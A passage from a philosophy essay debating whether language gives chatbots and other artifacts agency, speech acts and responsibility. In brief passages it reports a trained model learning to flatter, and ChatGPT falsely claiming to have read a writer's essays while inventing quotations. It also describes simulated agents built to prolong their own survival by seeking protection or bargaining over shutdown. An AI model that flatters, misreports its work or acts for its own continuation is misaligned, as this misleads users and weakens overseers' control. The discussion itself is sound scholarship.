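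The agreement does not carry over to a chatbot, because each of these philosophers requires more than the ability to produce sentences. Davidson requires interaction with the world, Frankfurt and Taylor require desires, Brandom requires commitments that the speaker can keep, and Clark and Dennett require words that guide the speaker's own behaviour. A human child usually has the beginnings of all these before its first sentence. Engineers can now build a system that produces sentences without first giving it the other abilities, and whether it has them too depends on how it is made and what keeps it running.

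## Objections from how artifacts are made and sustained

Animals have to find food, repair their bodies and avoid whatever would kill them. A chatbot does none of this, because a company pays for its electricity, replaces its hardware and decides what it is for. Several critics think this difference limits how much agency language can give an artifact, and some conclude that language gives it none.

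### Three conditions of minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out an influential account of minimal agency in *Defining Agency* (2009). As Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) recount in *Transforming Agency*, the three compared definitions from software engineering, robotics, philosophy and psychology. What these had in common was the idea of "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". They divided this idea into three conditions, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient:

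1. Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system itself initiates and adjusts its exchange with its surroundings.
3. Normativity: it does this according to norms, so that the exchange can go well or badly for it.

Symons and Abumusab explain the asymmetry by contrasting a gliding bird with a drifting cloud. The cloud's path depends entirely on its physical properties and the conditions around it. The air carries the bird too, but the bird makes small movements that change its course. It doesn't have to make them constantly, but it must be able to make them at certain times. The adjustment must also come from the agent. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the movement serves the patient's health, but only the nurse is acting.

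A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its components and the membrane around them. Because it has to keep doing this, sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are bad for it, whatever anyone thinks. It also changes its own course to reach the sugar. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that norms can arise above the level of metabolism. People develop habits that form an identity and then act to preserve it, as when a philosopher struggles over a sentence because she wants to do philosophy well.

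Like Dung's five dimensions, these conditions don't mention language, so language can contribute only by helping a system meet them or by adding to what the system can do once it meets them.

### Whether a chatbot meets them

Symons and Abumusab think chatbots meet the conditions at the level of conversation. They argue that if a conversation is taking place, it has distinguishable participants, and the chatbot is one of them. Replying that a chatbot can't really converse because it isn't an agent would assume the point in dispute. They think the choice of level is legitimate because different descriptions of a thing suit different purposes. A wine taster and a wine buyer, for example, attend to different properties of the same bottle.

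Symons and Abumusab point to chatbots' built-in rules for the other two conditions. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had 23 rules for ethical conversation, and ChatGPT and its competitors also follow rules of some kind. A chatbot shapes the conversation by adjusting its replies to fit these rules. They conclude that it shows some asymmetry and regulates itself by norms, as organisms do.

Barandiaran, the 2009 definition's first author, disagrees. He and Almendros conclude that language models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and only partly meet the asymmetry condition.

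On individuality, they argue that a language model does not produce or maintain itself, and that it is hard even to say what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the network, the fixed network itself, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is processing. Dependence on others can't be the whole problem, since a patient in intensive care also depends on machines and staff. But the patient's body still makes its own cells, whereas no part of a chatbot maintains itself by conversing.

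Language helps an artifact meet the asymmetry condition. A language model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and the exchange leaves no trace in the model itself. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly creates the situation it responds to. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some control over his life by leaving himself notes. When engineers add a memory, tools and instructions to plan, the system contributes still more to its own behaviour. On this account, language moves an artifact closer to agency, but the artifact is still not an agent because it fails the other conditions.

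Barandiaran and Almendros argue that chatbots fail the normativity condition because nothing a chatbot does puts its existence at risk, and the measure of error that guides its training comes from outside. As further evidence, they note that chatbots can often find mistakes in their earlier answers when asked, but do not notice them otherwise. This evidence is now weak, because they also report that developers have built self-evaluation into many reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But even a model that caught every mistake unprompted would fail their condition, because its existence would not depend on catching them.

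Their argument about norms has roughly this form:

1. An agent regulates its exchange with its surroundings according to norms.
2. Those norms must arise from the system's own activity of keeping itself in existence.
3. A chatbot's norms come from its training and from rules that its developers chose.
4. So a chatbot is not an agent.

Symons and Abumusab accept the first and third steps, so they have to reject the second. They summarize the 2009 conditions as requiring an agent to regulate its activity in relation to certain norms or rules, without saying where the norms must come from. This summary leaves out something important in the original definition, but the definition itself could be too strict.

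Without the second step, it is hard to explain why a bacterium is an agent and a thermostat isn't. If a thermostat sticks at 30 degrees, the room is too hot for the people in it, but nothing has gone wrong for the thermostat. A bacterium that swims into poison has gone wrong by a standard that exists because of what the bacterium is.

A biologist could alter a bacterium so that it swims towards a pollutant instead of sugar. The biologist chose the target, and reaching it does nothing for the bacterium's survival. But the bacterium steers with the same equipment as its unaltered relatives, and it would be odd to say that they act while it merely moves. If it acts, at least some of the norms that guide an agent can be built in.

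Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the altered bacterium still maintains itself and so still has norms of its own, while a chatbot has only borrowed norms. This is a good answer, but it changes the requirement. The system now only needs to be something for which things can go well or badly, and the norm behind a particular action can come from anywhere. That is a reasonable condition for having a stake in one's actions. It seems too strong a condition for acting at all, if acting only requires steering towards a goal across many situations, which is all that Dung's minimal goal-directedness requires.

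Barandiaran and Almendros don't think language models are therefore trivial. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks" and reject the popular comparison with a parrot as unfair to both, because parrots are living agents and language models do far more than repeat. They also think much of the added agency goes to the user. A writer whose software keeps suggesting the next phrase may accept a suggestion as what she meant to say, although she had not yet thought of it. They call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms partly in the writer and partly in her exchange with the machine. If they are right, a chatbot that accomplishes a great deal may be evidence of increased human agency.

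### Goals that someone else supplied

A more familiar objection is that an artifact's goals belong to its maker. An agent pursues its own goals, but a chess program has the goal of winning only in the sense that a programmer wanted it to win. This objection holds only if a goal that comes from someone else cannot be one's own.

If a goal that came from outside an agent could not be its own, most human goals would not be our own either. Nobody chose to enjoy sweet food or to care more about their own children than about other people's. Evolution produced these tendencies. A goal can also be a person's own when someone else intended her to have it. This matters because engineers, unlike evolution, have intentions, and so might compete with an artifact for ownership of its goals. A couple may decide before their daughter is born that she will be a violinist, and may teach and reward her until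 she wants it as much as they do. If at thirty she practises because she loves the music, the goal is hers, although her parents designed it.

The goal seems to be hers because of its present role in her life. She pursues it when her parents aren't there, makes other plans around it and could give it up if she came to think it wasn't worth the trouble. Barandiaran and Almendros accept something similar when they write that a system able to create its own norms could also adopt norms from outside, but would be open to revolting against them. Their complaint about language models must therefore be that the models have nothing of their own with which to accept or resist goals, not simply that someone else supplied the goals.

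The goals that artifacts acquire in training fall between these cases. Developers don't write a language model's tendencies down one by one. They choose texts and a measure of success, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well. The result may differ from what the developers wanted. For example, people often rate flattering answers highly, so a model trained on human ratings may learn to flatter when its developers wanted honesty. Similarly, evolution favours reproduction but has produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. In both cases, the resulting tendency doesn't simply belong to whatever shaped it.

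However, an unintended tendency counts as a goal only if it persists when circumstances change and leads the system to find new ways around obstacles. A car with badly aligned wheels pulls to the left although no engineer wanted it to, but the car isn't trying to go left. Some trained tendencies may meet both conditions, and an experimenter can check whether they do.

Goals that come from a prompt are more dependent. Someone who asks a language agent to book a table for four gives it a goal that lasts only until the booking is made. A waiter, who is clearly an agent, also carries out other people's orders, but he has his own reasons for doing so, such as his wages, and he can quit. A language agent may have no goal of its own that gives it a reason to pursue the user's goal, and perhaps it cannot ask whether the user's goal is worth pursuing.

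A weaker objection still seems right. Supplied goals don't prevent an artifact from being an agent, but they reduce its autonomy if it cannot question or replace them. Linguistic competence lets an artifact pursue many more goals, but it can also reduce its autonomy further by making it easier for others to choose those goals. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that people can direct a language model in ordinary words, without translating their wishes into code.

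### Producing likely text and pursuing a goal

Someone may accept that a supplied goal can become a system's own and still doubt that a language model pursues any goal. Butlin, who defends the agency of reinforcement-learning systems, has raised the worry that sampling from a statistical model of human language does not look like pursuing goals. To choose its next word, a language model gives every item in its vocabulary a score, turns the highest scores into probabilities and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to a roulette wheel with segments of different sizes. After "Elephants don't play", the segment for "chess" is large, partly because the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote a well-known paper called "Elephants Don't Play Chess".

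Suppose a language agent looking for a restaurant table writes that it will first check whether the restaurant opens on Sundays. It may write this because people who describe booking a table often write such things. That explanation refers only to what people tend to write, not to what the system is trying to achieve.

A language agent's behavior can be explained both by random sampling and by a goal. A sentence it generates triggers a search, the search shows that a restaurant is closed on Sundays, and the model continues from text that now includes this result. If the system then tries Monday or another restaurant, and would also have coped with a full dining room or a broken website, its goal explains a pattern that no single random draw explains. Sampling is then the mechanism by which the system pursues the goal. Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar point about humans, whose agency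 also looks like a collection of random processes at the level of neurons, where what matters is how the processes fit together.

Butlin's argument about reinforcement learning suggests a further reply. Developers train reasoning models with this method, rewarding correct steps or answers. The model then becomes more likely to produce some words because they led to success in training, not only because people often write them. This brings it closer to the systems Butlin counts as minimal agents.

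Cases where the likely text would not serve the goal would be a useful test. For example, people may usually advise telephoning a restaurant, but the agent has just discovered that this one has no telephone. An agent that often suggested calling anyway would be imitating people who pursue goals. A chatbot without tools is harder to test, since it learns how its advice turned out only if the user comes back and reports it.

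In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), Maud van Lier and Gorka Muñoz-Gil offer a model of what is missing. On their model, an agent's actions and goals always depend on the history it can access, its repertoire of possible actions and its environment. Its actions and goals in turn change all three. For example, a cook who burns a sauce remembers it, learns to use a lower heat and has a dirty pan. These changes affect what she does next, and perhaps what she wants to cook.

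Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents by this standard, but that engineers might build systems that meet it by combining existing designs. One is the simulated town of Joon Sung Park and colleagues, which gives the model a usable history because its characters store memories in words and use them to plan. Another is Coscientist, a system by Daniil Boiko and colleagues in which a language model designs and carries out chemistry experiments, which gives it an environment that its actions can change.

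Their standard is a threshold, like Barandiaran's, but it does not require a metabolism or any risk of death. Language still has an important role, because the memories and plans in such systems are largely sentences. The repertoire is probably the hardest part to meet. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so an agent that burns the sauce can leave itself a note about the heat, but it does not become a more skilful cook as a person would.

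### A body, participation and something at stake

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) question whether a chatbot has language in the relevant sense. Like Barandiaran and Almendros, they take an enactive approach, which treats the mind as something living bodies do in dealing with the world. They argue that large claims about language models assume that a language is a complete and stable thing that a model could capture, and that text data contain everything essential about it.

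Birhane and McGann reject both, because they regard language as a practice that includes tone, gesture, hesitation and what people leave unsaid, most of which is never written down. They compare language models to aeroplanes. Building an Airbus is a great achievement, but it doesn't teach us much about how hummingbirds fly, and producing fluent text may be just as remote from what people do when they talk.

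Birhane and McGann describe three features of human language that they find missing in language models. The first is embodiment. People who misunderstand each other can agree on what their words mean by pointing at something, trying it together or drawing on a shared experience. A language model has no such experience to fall back on. Birhane and McGann compare it to a video game that generates new landscape as the player walks. The player never reaches the edge of the world, but the detail runs out when the player looks closely at a rock.

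The second feature is participation. A job interview, for example, is under way, with its own expectations, before anyone speaks, and each remark responds to the other person and changes what can come next. When Birhane talked with ChatGPT in April 2023, the program kept replying to the latest prompt but did not keep track of the discussion as a whole. Birhane and McGann write that such a model is no more a collaborator than a sculptor's clay is.

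The last is precariousness. A living body must constantly act to keep from falling apart, and each action creates new needs. Social life is precarious too, since people can lose their standing, work or safety through what they say. According to Birhane and McGann, this continual risk drives agency. They conclude that language models in their present form cannot be linguistic agents "the way humans are".

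Chatbots may be linguistic agents of a different kind from humans. Tobias Froese, as Chen and Chen (2026) report in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, argues that the most advanced language models make sense of things in a non-biological way, through a body that technology provides. Some of the evidence is also out of date. A chatbot that lost track of a conversation in 2023 shows a limitation of that program, and systems that store notes about a user can now resume a conversation weeks later. Although this doesn't give them bodies, it makes them more like participants in the conversation.

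The comparison with clay also seems exaggerated. Clay resists a sculptor's hands, but a chatbot can point out that her plan contradicts something she said an hour ago, and she may change the plan as a result. The chatbot has then contributed something she had not thought of, whether or not it has made an assertion of its own.

The argument about risk is harder to answer. If a chatbot gives terrible advice, the user may lose money and the company may lose a customer, but nothing in the exchange itself leaves the chatbot worse off. Birhane and McGann suggest that the simplest real linguistic activity is more like our exchanges with babies who can't yet speak, or perhaps with pets, than like producing grammatical sentences. On that view, a dog at play comes closer to real linguistic activity than a chatbot does, and fluency is poor evidence even of linguistic agency, let alone of agency in general.

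### An artifact that can die

Engineers can try to add risk, as Chen and Chen, of Shantou University in China, did in August 2026. They turned Birhane and McGann's three features into criteria for artifacts, and say an artifact has synthetic linguistic agency if it meets all three within one continuing history. They judge that a chatbot without memory meets none, a personal assistant with lasting memory meets only participation, and six earlier systems meet all three. In one of these systems, DECIDE-SIM, four agents based on language models lose power every turn, shut down permanently if they run out, and negotiate with one another over power transfers.

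Chen and Chen use broad criteria for participation in language. They count a news recommender as a participant because its choice of articles is a kind of statement and the reader's clicks are a kind of reply. Birhane and McGann would be unlikely to agree that a recommender participates in language.

Chen and Chen then built a simulated agent whose words affect how long it lasts. It starts with 350 points of health, which can only fall, and it dies at zero. Damage also makes it more fragile, so that the same event does almost twice as much harm near death as at the start. In each encounter a partner makes a request in either a polite or a businesslike style. The agent can answer or refuse, and it can ask for protection by appealing to its vulnerability or by offering an exchange. Each encounter also brings four points of ageing damage unless the partner protects it. Leaving aside fragility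 and random variation, the damage is as follows:

| Choice | If the partner protects it | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse in silence | not possible | 4 |
| Refuse, but appeal for protection | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Answer, and appeal or offer an exchange | 1.75 | 5.75 |

Suppose an answer brings protection with probability *p*. The expected damage is 1.75 + 4(1 − *p*), which is less than the 4 points for silence when *p* is above about 0.44. So the agent should speak up in this way only if it has good reason to expect help. It estimates its chances from its history, giving more weight to requests in a similar style and to its experience with the same partner. It then favours the action that it expects to leave it with the most life.

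The researchers let these agents develop over 60 encounters in two simulated worlds with opposite customs. In one world, partners who made polite requests tended to respond to appeals, and businesslike partners to offers of exchange. In the other, it was the reverse. Each world had 100 agents, and the researchers repeated the experiment with a second population.

The agents learned the customs of their own world and applied them to requests and speakers they had not met. When Chen and Chen scrambled the record of which style had gone with which outcome, most of the agents' preference for those customs disappeared. Choosing the right kind of answer raised the chance of protection by about a third. Agents that used what they had learned about styles and partners lasted about 1.5 encounters longer than agents that ignored these differences, a gain of more than 5 per cent. They also outlived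 agents that always made the same choice, including those that always stayed silent. An agent's health had only a slight effect on its choices.

Chen and Chen continued the same lives under different rules to isolate the effect of having something at stake. Some agents remained mortal, some got their health back after every encounter, and some suffered no damage and collected points instead. Well-chosen words won protection by a similar margin in all three cases, but a good choice left only the mortal agents in better health at the next encounter.

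Part of this result was certain in advance, since damage cannot carry over if the researchers remove it. It is more informative that the other agents went on using language effectively. An artifact evidently doesn't need to be mortal to learn which words work on people, or at least on simulated partners. But when an artifact is mortal, its words also help determine its own future, a feature that Birhane and McGann find lacking in chatbots.

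The experiment is much less informative about linguistic competence. The agent picks one of four actions, and a separate program turns the choice into fixed wording. Two coloured lamps could have replaced the appeal and the offer if the partners had responded to them in the same way. Chen and Chen also tested only one set of rules, with scripted partners and no human participants.

The agent would not satisfy Barandiaran and Almendros either, because it does not produce or repair itself, and Chen and Chen gave it both the aim of preserving its remaining life and an exact model of how its body deteriorates. They acknowledge that norms generated by a system's own organisation would be a stronger achievement. The agent's death is also less final than an animal's, since the researchers saved each adult agent and ran it forward several times from the same moment to compare different futures. They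 propose to give a later version a physical body, with some damage that is irreversible.

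## Whether an artifact's words are its own speech acts

Chen and Chen's simulated agent can appeal for protection, but appealing is itself an action. If the program isn't an agent, it has only produced the words of an appeal. This suggests an argument that reverses the claim about language:

1. A being has language in the full sense only if it can do things with words, such as assert, ask and promise.
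2. Asserting, asking and promising are actions, and only an agent can act.
3. So whatever has language in the full sense is already an agent.
4. So language cannot be what makes it an agent.

The argument only excludes the possibility that language turns a non-agent into an agent. Lifting weights requires muscles and also strengthens them, and similarly a child who already acts may become more of an agent by learning to promise. Excluding that possibility matters little for children, who clearly do things before they talk, but it matters a great deal for a chatbot, because producing words is nearly all it does. If a chatbot isn't an agent on other grounds, it doesn't have language in the full sense, and the common belief that speakers are fuller agents doesn't apply to it.

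### What asserting and promising require

A speech act is something a speaker does in saying something. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr, 2025) gives examples including assertions, promises, requests, orders and declarations, such as naming a child at a baptism. Uttering the right sentence is not enough to perform a speech act. An actor who says "I promise to marry you" on stage hasn't promised anything.

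Philosophers disagree about what else a speech act needs. Many follow Paul Grice's account, described in Stone and Stojnić's *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026). On this account, a speaker intends to change what the hearer thinks by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. A man who tells his neighbour that her tyre is flat wants her to believe him because she sees that he is trying to tell her. If he leaves a nail on her doormat, she may reach the same belief, but he hasn't told her anything.

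In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that performing speech acts requires a theory of mind, the ability to understand others' mental states. He thinks this ability requires understanding causes, which he says language models cannot do. His conclusion therefore depends on a claim about what models can learn, and that claim might be false of later models even if it is true of today's.

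According to *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023), Bernard Williams proposed a different condition, which is that someone can assert something sincerely only if they could also choose to assert it insincerely. A thermometer can give a wrong reading, but it doesn't meet this condition because it can't lie.

A third approach, which Brandom shares, looks at the commitments a speaker takes on by speaking. Löhr adds that the speaker owes these commitments to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to that friend to have a good reason for saying so. If she promises to mow a neighbour's lawn and doesn't, the neighbour can complain in a way that a passer-by can't.

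Promising is more demanding than asserting because a promise concerns the speaker's future conduct. The speaker must still exist when the time comes, remember the promise and be able to keep it, whereas a person who asserts that it rained last week has nothing more to do. A system might therefore be able to make assertions but not promises. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites the philosopher Reto Gubelmann among those who deny that language models perform any speech acts, and Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne for the view that they may perform only assertions.

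### Two arguments that chatbots do not speak

Gubelmann (2024) argues that language models aren't speakers, because a speaker must be able to perform speech acts, speech acts require intentions, and language models have no intentions. He imagines a tortoise whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out the solution to a passing walker's worst problem. Gubelmann thinks the tortoise hasn't told the walker anything, and that ChatGPT doesn't tell anyone anything either, although it is far more likely to produce good advice.

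Gubelmann decides whether a system has intentions by asking whether we can sensibly distinguish its malfunctions from its deliberate wrong answers. If ChatGPT gives a hunter useless advice about finding deer, it may have made an error. If it could instead have given bad advice on purpose, to protect the deer, it would have an intention. A human police officer can misread a number plate or deliberately write down the wrong number. Gubelmann holds that a robot officer controlled by a neural network could only predict well or badly.

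An experimenter could apply part of this test by checking whether a system's advice about deer gets worse only when a real deer is at risk. But Gubelmann also requires that the goal of protecting deer come from the system itself and not from another mechanism that its makers imposed, and no result of that experiment could establish this. He takes this requirement from Kant's distinction between mechanisms, such as watches, whose purpose comes from a maker, and organisms, which maintain themselves.

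Gubelmann grants that language models complicate this distinction, because during training the parts of a network come to perform tasks that no engineer assigned to them. He still classes the models as mechanisms because they have no purposes of their own. He also suggests that "artificial speaker" may be a contradiction, because a machine that acquired its own purposes would no longer be artificial in Kant's sense.

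This is essentially the earlier objection about supplied goals and self-maintenance, and the reply is again that a goal someone else designed can become one's own. Gubelmann starts from the premise that chatbots do not act and infers that they do not speak. This argument is not circular, because the reasons for denying that language models have intentions do not mention speech. But it would be circular to add that chatbots cannot be agents because they do not really speak, and just as circular to argue that a chatbot acts because it makes assertions and asserting is an action.

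Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion from Jürgen Habermas's philosophy. For Habermas, a competent speaker makes three claims that others can challenge: that what she says is true, that it is appropriate for her to say it, and that she is sincere. A manager who asks an employee to stay late because an order has come in implies that there is an order, that she has the authority to ask, and that she means it.

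Monti thinks a chatbot cannot make any of these claims in its own right. Its statements of fact derive statistically from people's texts, it is not a peer in its users' social world, and it has no inner states to be sincere about. He concludes that chatbots show "communicative performance without full communicative competence" and calls them linguistic machines instead of communicative agents. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly describe ChatGPT as an interlocutor without autonomous agency.

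Monti's three reasons are not equally good. A program that can look up a train in a live timetable has some access to the facts its sentence is about, even if it has never seen a train. Sincerity is harder to establish, because an observer can check whether a program's behaviour matches its words but not whether there is any belief or intention behind them. The social reason comes closest to being circular, because whether a chatbot can be a peer in conversation is part of the dispute. Monti therefore needs an independent account of what makes someone a peer. He might say that peers can lose something when others break an agreement with them. But then the chatbot would be excluded because it has nothing at stake, and the theory of communication would add little to the argument.

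### Meaning without a speaker

Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that disputes like these conflate separate dimensions of meaning and agency. Three questions help to separate them: whether a sentence means anything, whether anyone has asserted it, and who is responsible if it is false. When a display at a railway station shows that the 9.14 is late, the sentence is meaningful, the railway company asserts it through the display, and passengers can complain to the company if it is wrong. The answers are less clear for a chatbot's sentences.

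On the first question, Stone and Stojnić set out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. Output is meaningful only if whatever produced it had intentions to communicate.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Mallory rejects the first claim, at least if "meaningful" means literally meaningful. But he thinks that someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has learned something. He reconciles these views by treating conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. In a play, a banana can serve as Brutus's dagger, regardless of what its grower intended. A chatbot's text can likewise be a prop that leads us to imagine a speaker. People can learn facts from make-believe, as when someone finds a town on a map by picturing Italy as a boot.

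Mallory holds that users need not be deluded. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum took such reactions as evidence of delusion, but Mallory thinks the secretary could have been playing along.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third claim. According to Stone and Stojnić, they hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans. Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim, because even human words can have meanings that nobody intended. If someone tries to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake, what she said is false rather than meaningless. If a doctor accidentally texts a nurse a message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse carries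 out a test, the nurse is right that the sentence meant something.

On Stone and Stojnić's account, a word has its ordinary meaning if the process that selected it connects in the right way to the word's history. "Racket" for a noise and "racket" for sports equipment have different histories. A human speaker stores them as separate items, and a language model acquires different patterns for them from human text. Letters that a wave happens to leave in the sand have no such connection. Stone and Stojnić also compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves even though it doesn't follow the rules intentionally.

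The slips are imperfect evidence, because the doctor did intend to tell somebody something, and a chatbot may never intend to tell anybody anything. But if a chatbot outputs "the pharmacy opens at nine" and the user finds it shut until ten, the sentence seems plainly false. On Mallory's view it would be false only within a game, so Stone and Stojnić explain this case better.

They also insist that it takes little for output to be meaningful. They would say that even a mindless program that retrieves passages and stitches them together produces meaningful output, and they leave open whether a chatbot itself means anything by what it outputs. Meaningful output is therefore no evidence of agency. When people say that chatbots obviously have language, it may be obvious only that the output is meaningful.

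### Who asserts the words and who answers for them

Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation between the writer Amanda Guinzburg and ChatGPT about which of her essays to send to a literary agent. According to its output, ChatGPT was reading "every word", but it had not retrieved the essays, and the output included quotations that she had never written. A human assistant who wrote this would have been lying, but ChatGPT's false sentence was a lie only if somebody asserted it.

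With older programs it is easier to say who is speaking. A bank designs its form letters, so the bank makes the statements in them. Some philosophers likewise treat chatbots as proxies that speak for their owners. Stone and Stojnić point out that the engineers of a language model do not decide what its sentences convey, and nobody at OpenAI chose to tell Guinzburg that the program had read her essays. A company can still be responsible for statements nobody there chose, as when a tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice.

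Löhr thinks the proxy account is incomplete. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when we would normally hold someone responsible for an event but nobody is an appropriate candidate, usually because no human controlled or could have predicted it. One standard example is a lift that learns from a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings.

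Löhr argues that chatbots create a more personal kind of gap, the speech act responsibility gap. In one of his examples, a digital assistant tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, but that is the starting time in Hong Kong. When she complains, the assistant promises to be more careful. Her complaint seems to be against the assistant, which told her the time and made the promise, but it doesn't seem able to bear the responsibility. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, which would leave us with no words for what they do, or we must broaden our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers the second option.

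In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) takes the opposite view, that only the humans in such an exchange carry commitments. Having a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you. Fenoglio argues that no increase in capabilities can by itself put a system in that position, though he leaves open whether future institutions could.

Denying that chatbots speak seems to cause fewer problems than Löhr suggests. Drivers say that the satnav told them to turn left, but they blame the manufacturer or themselves without much confusion. Companies can also owe things to particular customers, so a customer can have a personal complaint against the company rather than the machine. And calling a chatbot responsible achieves little unless its behaviour can change as a result. A colleague's apology for getting a time zone wrong is worth something partly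 because she will check it next time. A chatbot's apology lacks that value if it makes the same mistake in the next conversation.

If the apology had changed the chatbot's later behavior, there would be more reason to treat the chatbot as responsible. This also makes Fenoglio's sharp distinction between position and capability less convincing. Parents gradually start holding children to their promises because the children become able to remember and keep them. Other people grant the position, but they have good reason to grant it only to something with the right abilities.

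Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, asks whether emails still make promises or job offers now that a language model may have written them. If a program answering a manager's email offers someone a job, that person can reasonably hold the manager to the offer, because he let the program write in his name. Someone who talks directly to a chatbot may have no comparable person to hold to what it says.

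### Whether acceptance can make an agent

AbuMusab, in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, defends the opposite conclusion to Gubelmann's. He argues that the capacity to converse is enough to make a chatbot a social agent, and sets three conditions for it:

1. The chatbot's replies are coherent and relevant to what the other person has said.
2. It can continue for a reasonable length of time and respond appropriately to unforeseen turns.
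3. It succeeds at an acceptable rate, which he suggests is about 70 per cent or higher, since people don't always succeed either.

None of these conditions mentions beliefs or intentions. In AbuMusab's example, John asks Jane whether she is coming to a party, she replies that she has to babysit, and John understands that she isn't coming. AbuMusab cites tests by Ruis and colleagues in which GPT-4 interpreted implied meanings like this correctly 84 per cent of the time, close to the human range of 86 to 92 per cent. He infers that conversation does not require higher-order mental states, such as beliefs about what Jane believes. This follows only if GPT-4 has no such states, and AbuMusab says elsewhere in the paper that he is agnostic about that.

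He also requires social acceptance. He considers the ability to converse a social property, meaning that part of having it is being treated in a certain way by others. In the same sense, a person is funny only if people laugh at her jokes.

A teddy bear that says "hi" when a child squeezes its paw is not a conversationalist, because it lacks the capacity to converse. The child may talk to it all afternoon, but it cannot respond to anything after the greeting. The same bear with a good language model inside would count as a conversationalist. AbuMusab's search-engine example keeps the capacity and removes the acceptance. If everyone regarded chatbots as a convenient way to search the web, the chatbots' replies would be exactly the same, but AbuMusab holds that they would no longer count as conversationalists. He adds that an actual search engine is not a social agent merely because it is popular.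 Popularity is a social property, but it doesn't enable a thing to perform social actions.

AbuMusab borrows a model from the philosopher Brian Epstein. In Epstein's example, a piece of paper is a dollar because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing printed it, and people's practices and attitudes make this the relevant condition. On AbuMusab's account, a chatbot is similarly a social agent because it can converse, and people's acceptance makes that capacity count.

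Acceptance can give something a status, but it's hard to see how it could give something an ability. If everyone stopped accepting dollars, a bill would no longer be money, though it would weigh the same. If everyone began to regard chatbots as search engines, they would lose their status as conversation partners, but they would still answer questions and change people's plans. A villager whose neighbours all refuse to speak to her loses her place in the community's conversations, but she can still act. Agency, as the capacity to act, is more like a bill's weight than its status as money. AbuMusab also doesn't settle whose acceptance counts, and warns that letting a majority decide such questions can have dire consequences.

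He assumes from the start that AI systems are agents and argues only that conversation makes some of them social agents, not that acceptance creates agency. His argument therefore supports only the conclusion that if a chatbot is already an agent, conversation gives it a kind of social agency that a silent machine lacks. It can't show that language turns an artifact into an agent, just as Gubelmann's argument can't provide independent evidence that a chatbot isn't one.

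### A promised reminder

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot to remind her to take her passport to work, and it replies, "I will remind you tomorrow." In one version of the case, the chatbot can contact her only by replying to her messages. In another, it has a calendar tool and creates an alert for eight the next morning. None of the papers discusses this example, but their accounts have fairly clear implications for it.

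| Account | No means of reminding her | With a calendar tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stone and Stojnić | Meaningful but false | Meaningful, and true if the alert arrives |
| Mallory | A promise only in make-believe | Still make-believe, though the alert is real |
| Gubelmann | No promise, because there is no intention | No promise, and a missing alert is a malfunction |
| Monti | A performance without a claim of its own | The same, though Ana can check the calendar |
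| Löhr | Ana has a complaint that nobody fits | The same complaint, but only if the alert fails |
| Fenoglio | The program has no commitment | The program still has no commitment |
| AbuMusab | A relevant reply, but arguably not a correct one | A relevant and correct reply |

The tool makes the sentence true, but on most of these accounts it does not make the sentence a promise. The program also gains efficacy, but from the tool rather than from language.

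The tool brings the program slightly closer to Bernard Williams's condition. The first version had no way of keeping its word, so it couldn't choose whether to keep or break it. With the tool, the program could output the same sentence and either create the alert or not. To lie, it would also have to represent what it was going to do and choose to say otherwise.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that people often describe language agents as storing and retrieving goals and breaking them into smaller ones. Suppose a third version of Ana's program also stores a note that it told her it would remind her. At eight the calendar service is down, so the program finds the note and sends her an email instead. If the email fails too, it tells her about the missed reminder the next time she writes.

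Gubelmann could still deny that the program promised anything, because Ana supplied the goal, and Fenoglio could deny it because nobody had given the program a position in which it could owe her something. But the program's words would now help keep it to a plan when circumstances change, which is part of what a promise does for a person. An experimenter could check this by deleting only the note. If the program then stopped looking for another way to reach Ana, the note would have been helping it pursue the goal, whether or not the original sentence was a promise.

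## Experiments on animals, children and adults

Ana's program keeps to its plan because it can reread a note it wrote. Psychologists have looked for similar effects in animals and people, who can already act without words. They have given their subjects symbols, or encouraged or prevented self-talk, and measured whether self-control improved or got worse. If words are tools for an agent, as Clark and Dennett think, these interventions should noticeably change the subjects' self-control.

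### Pointing at the smaller dish

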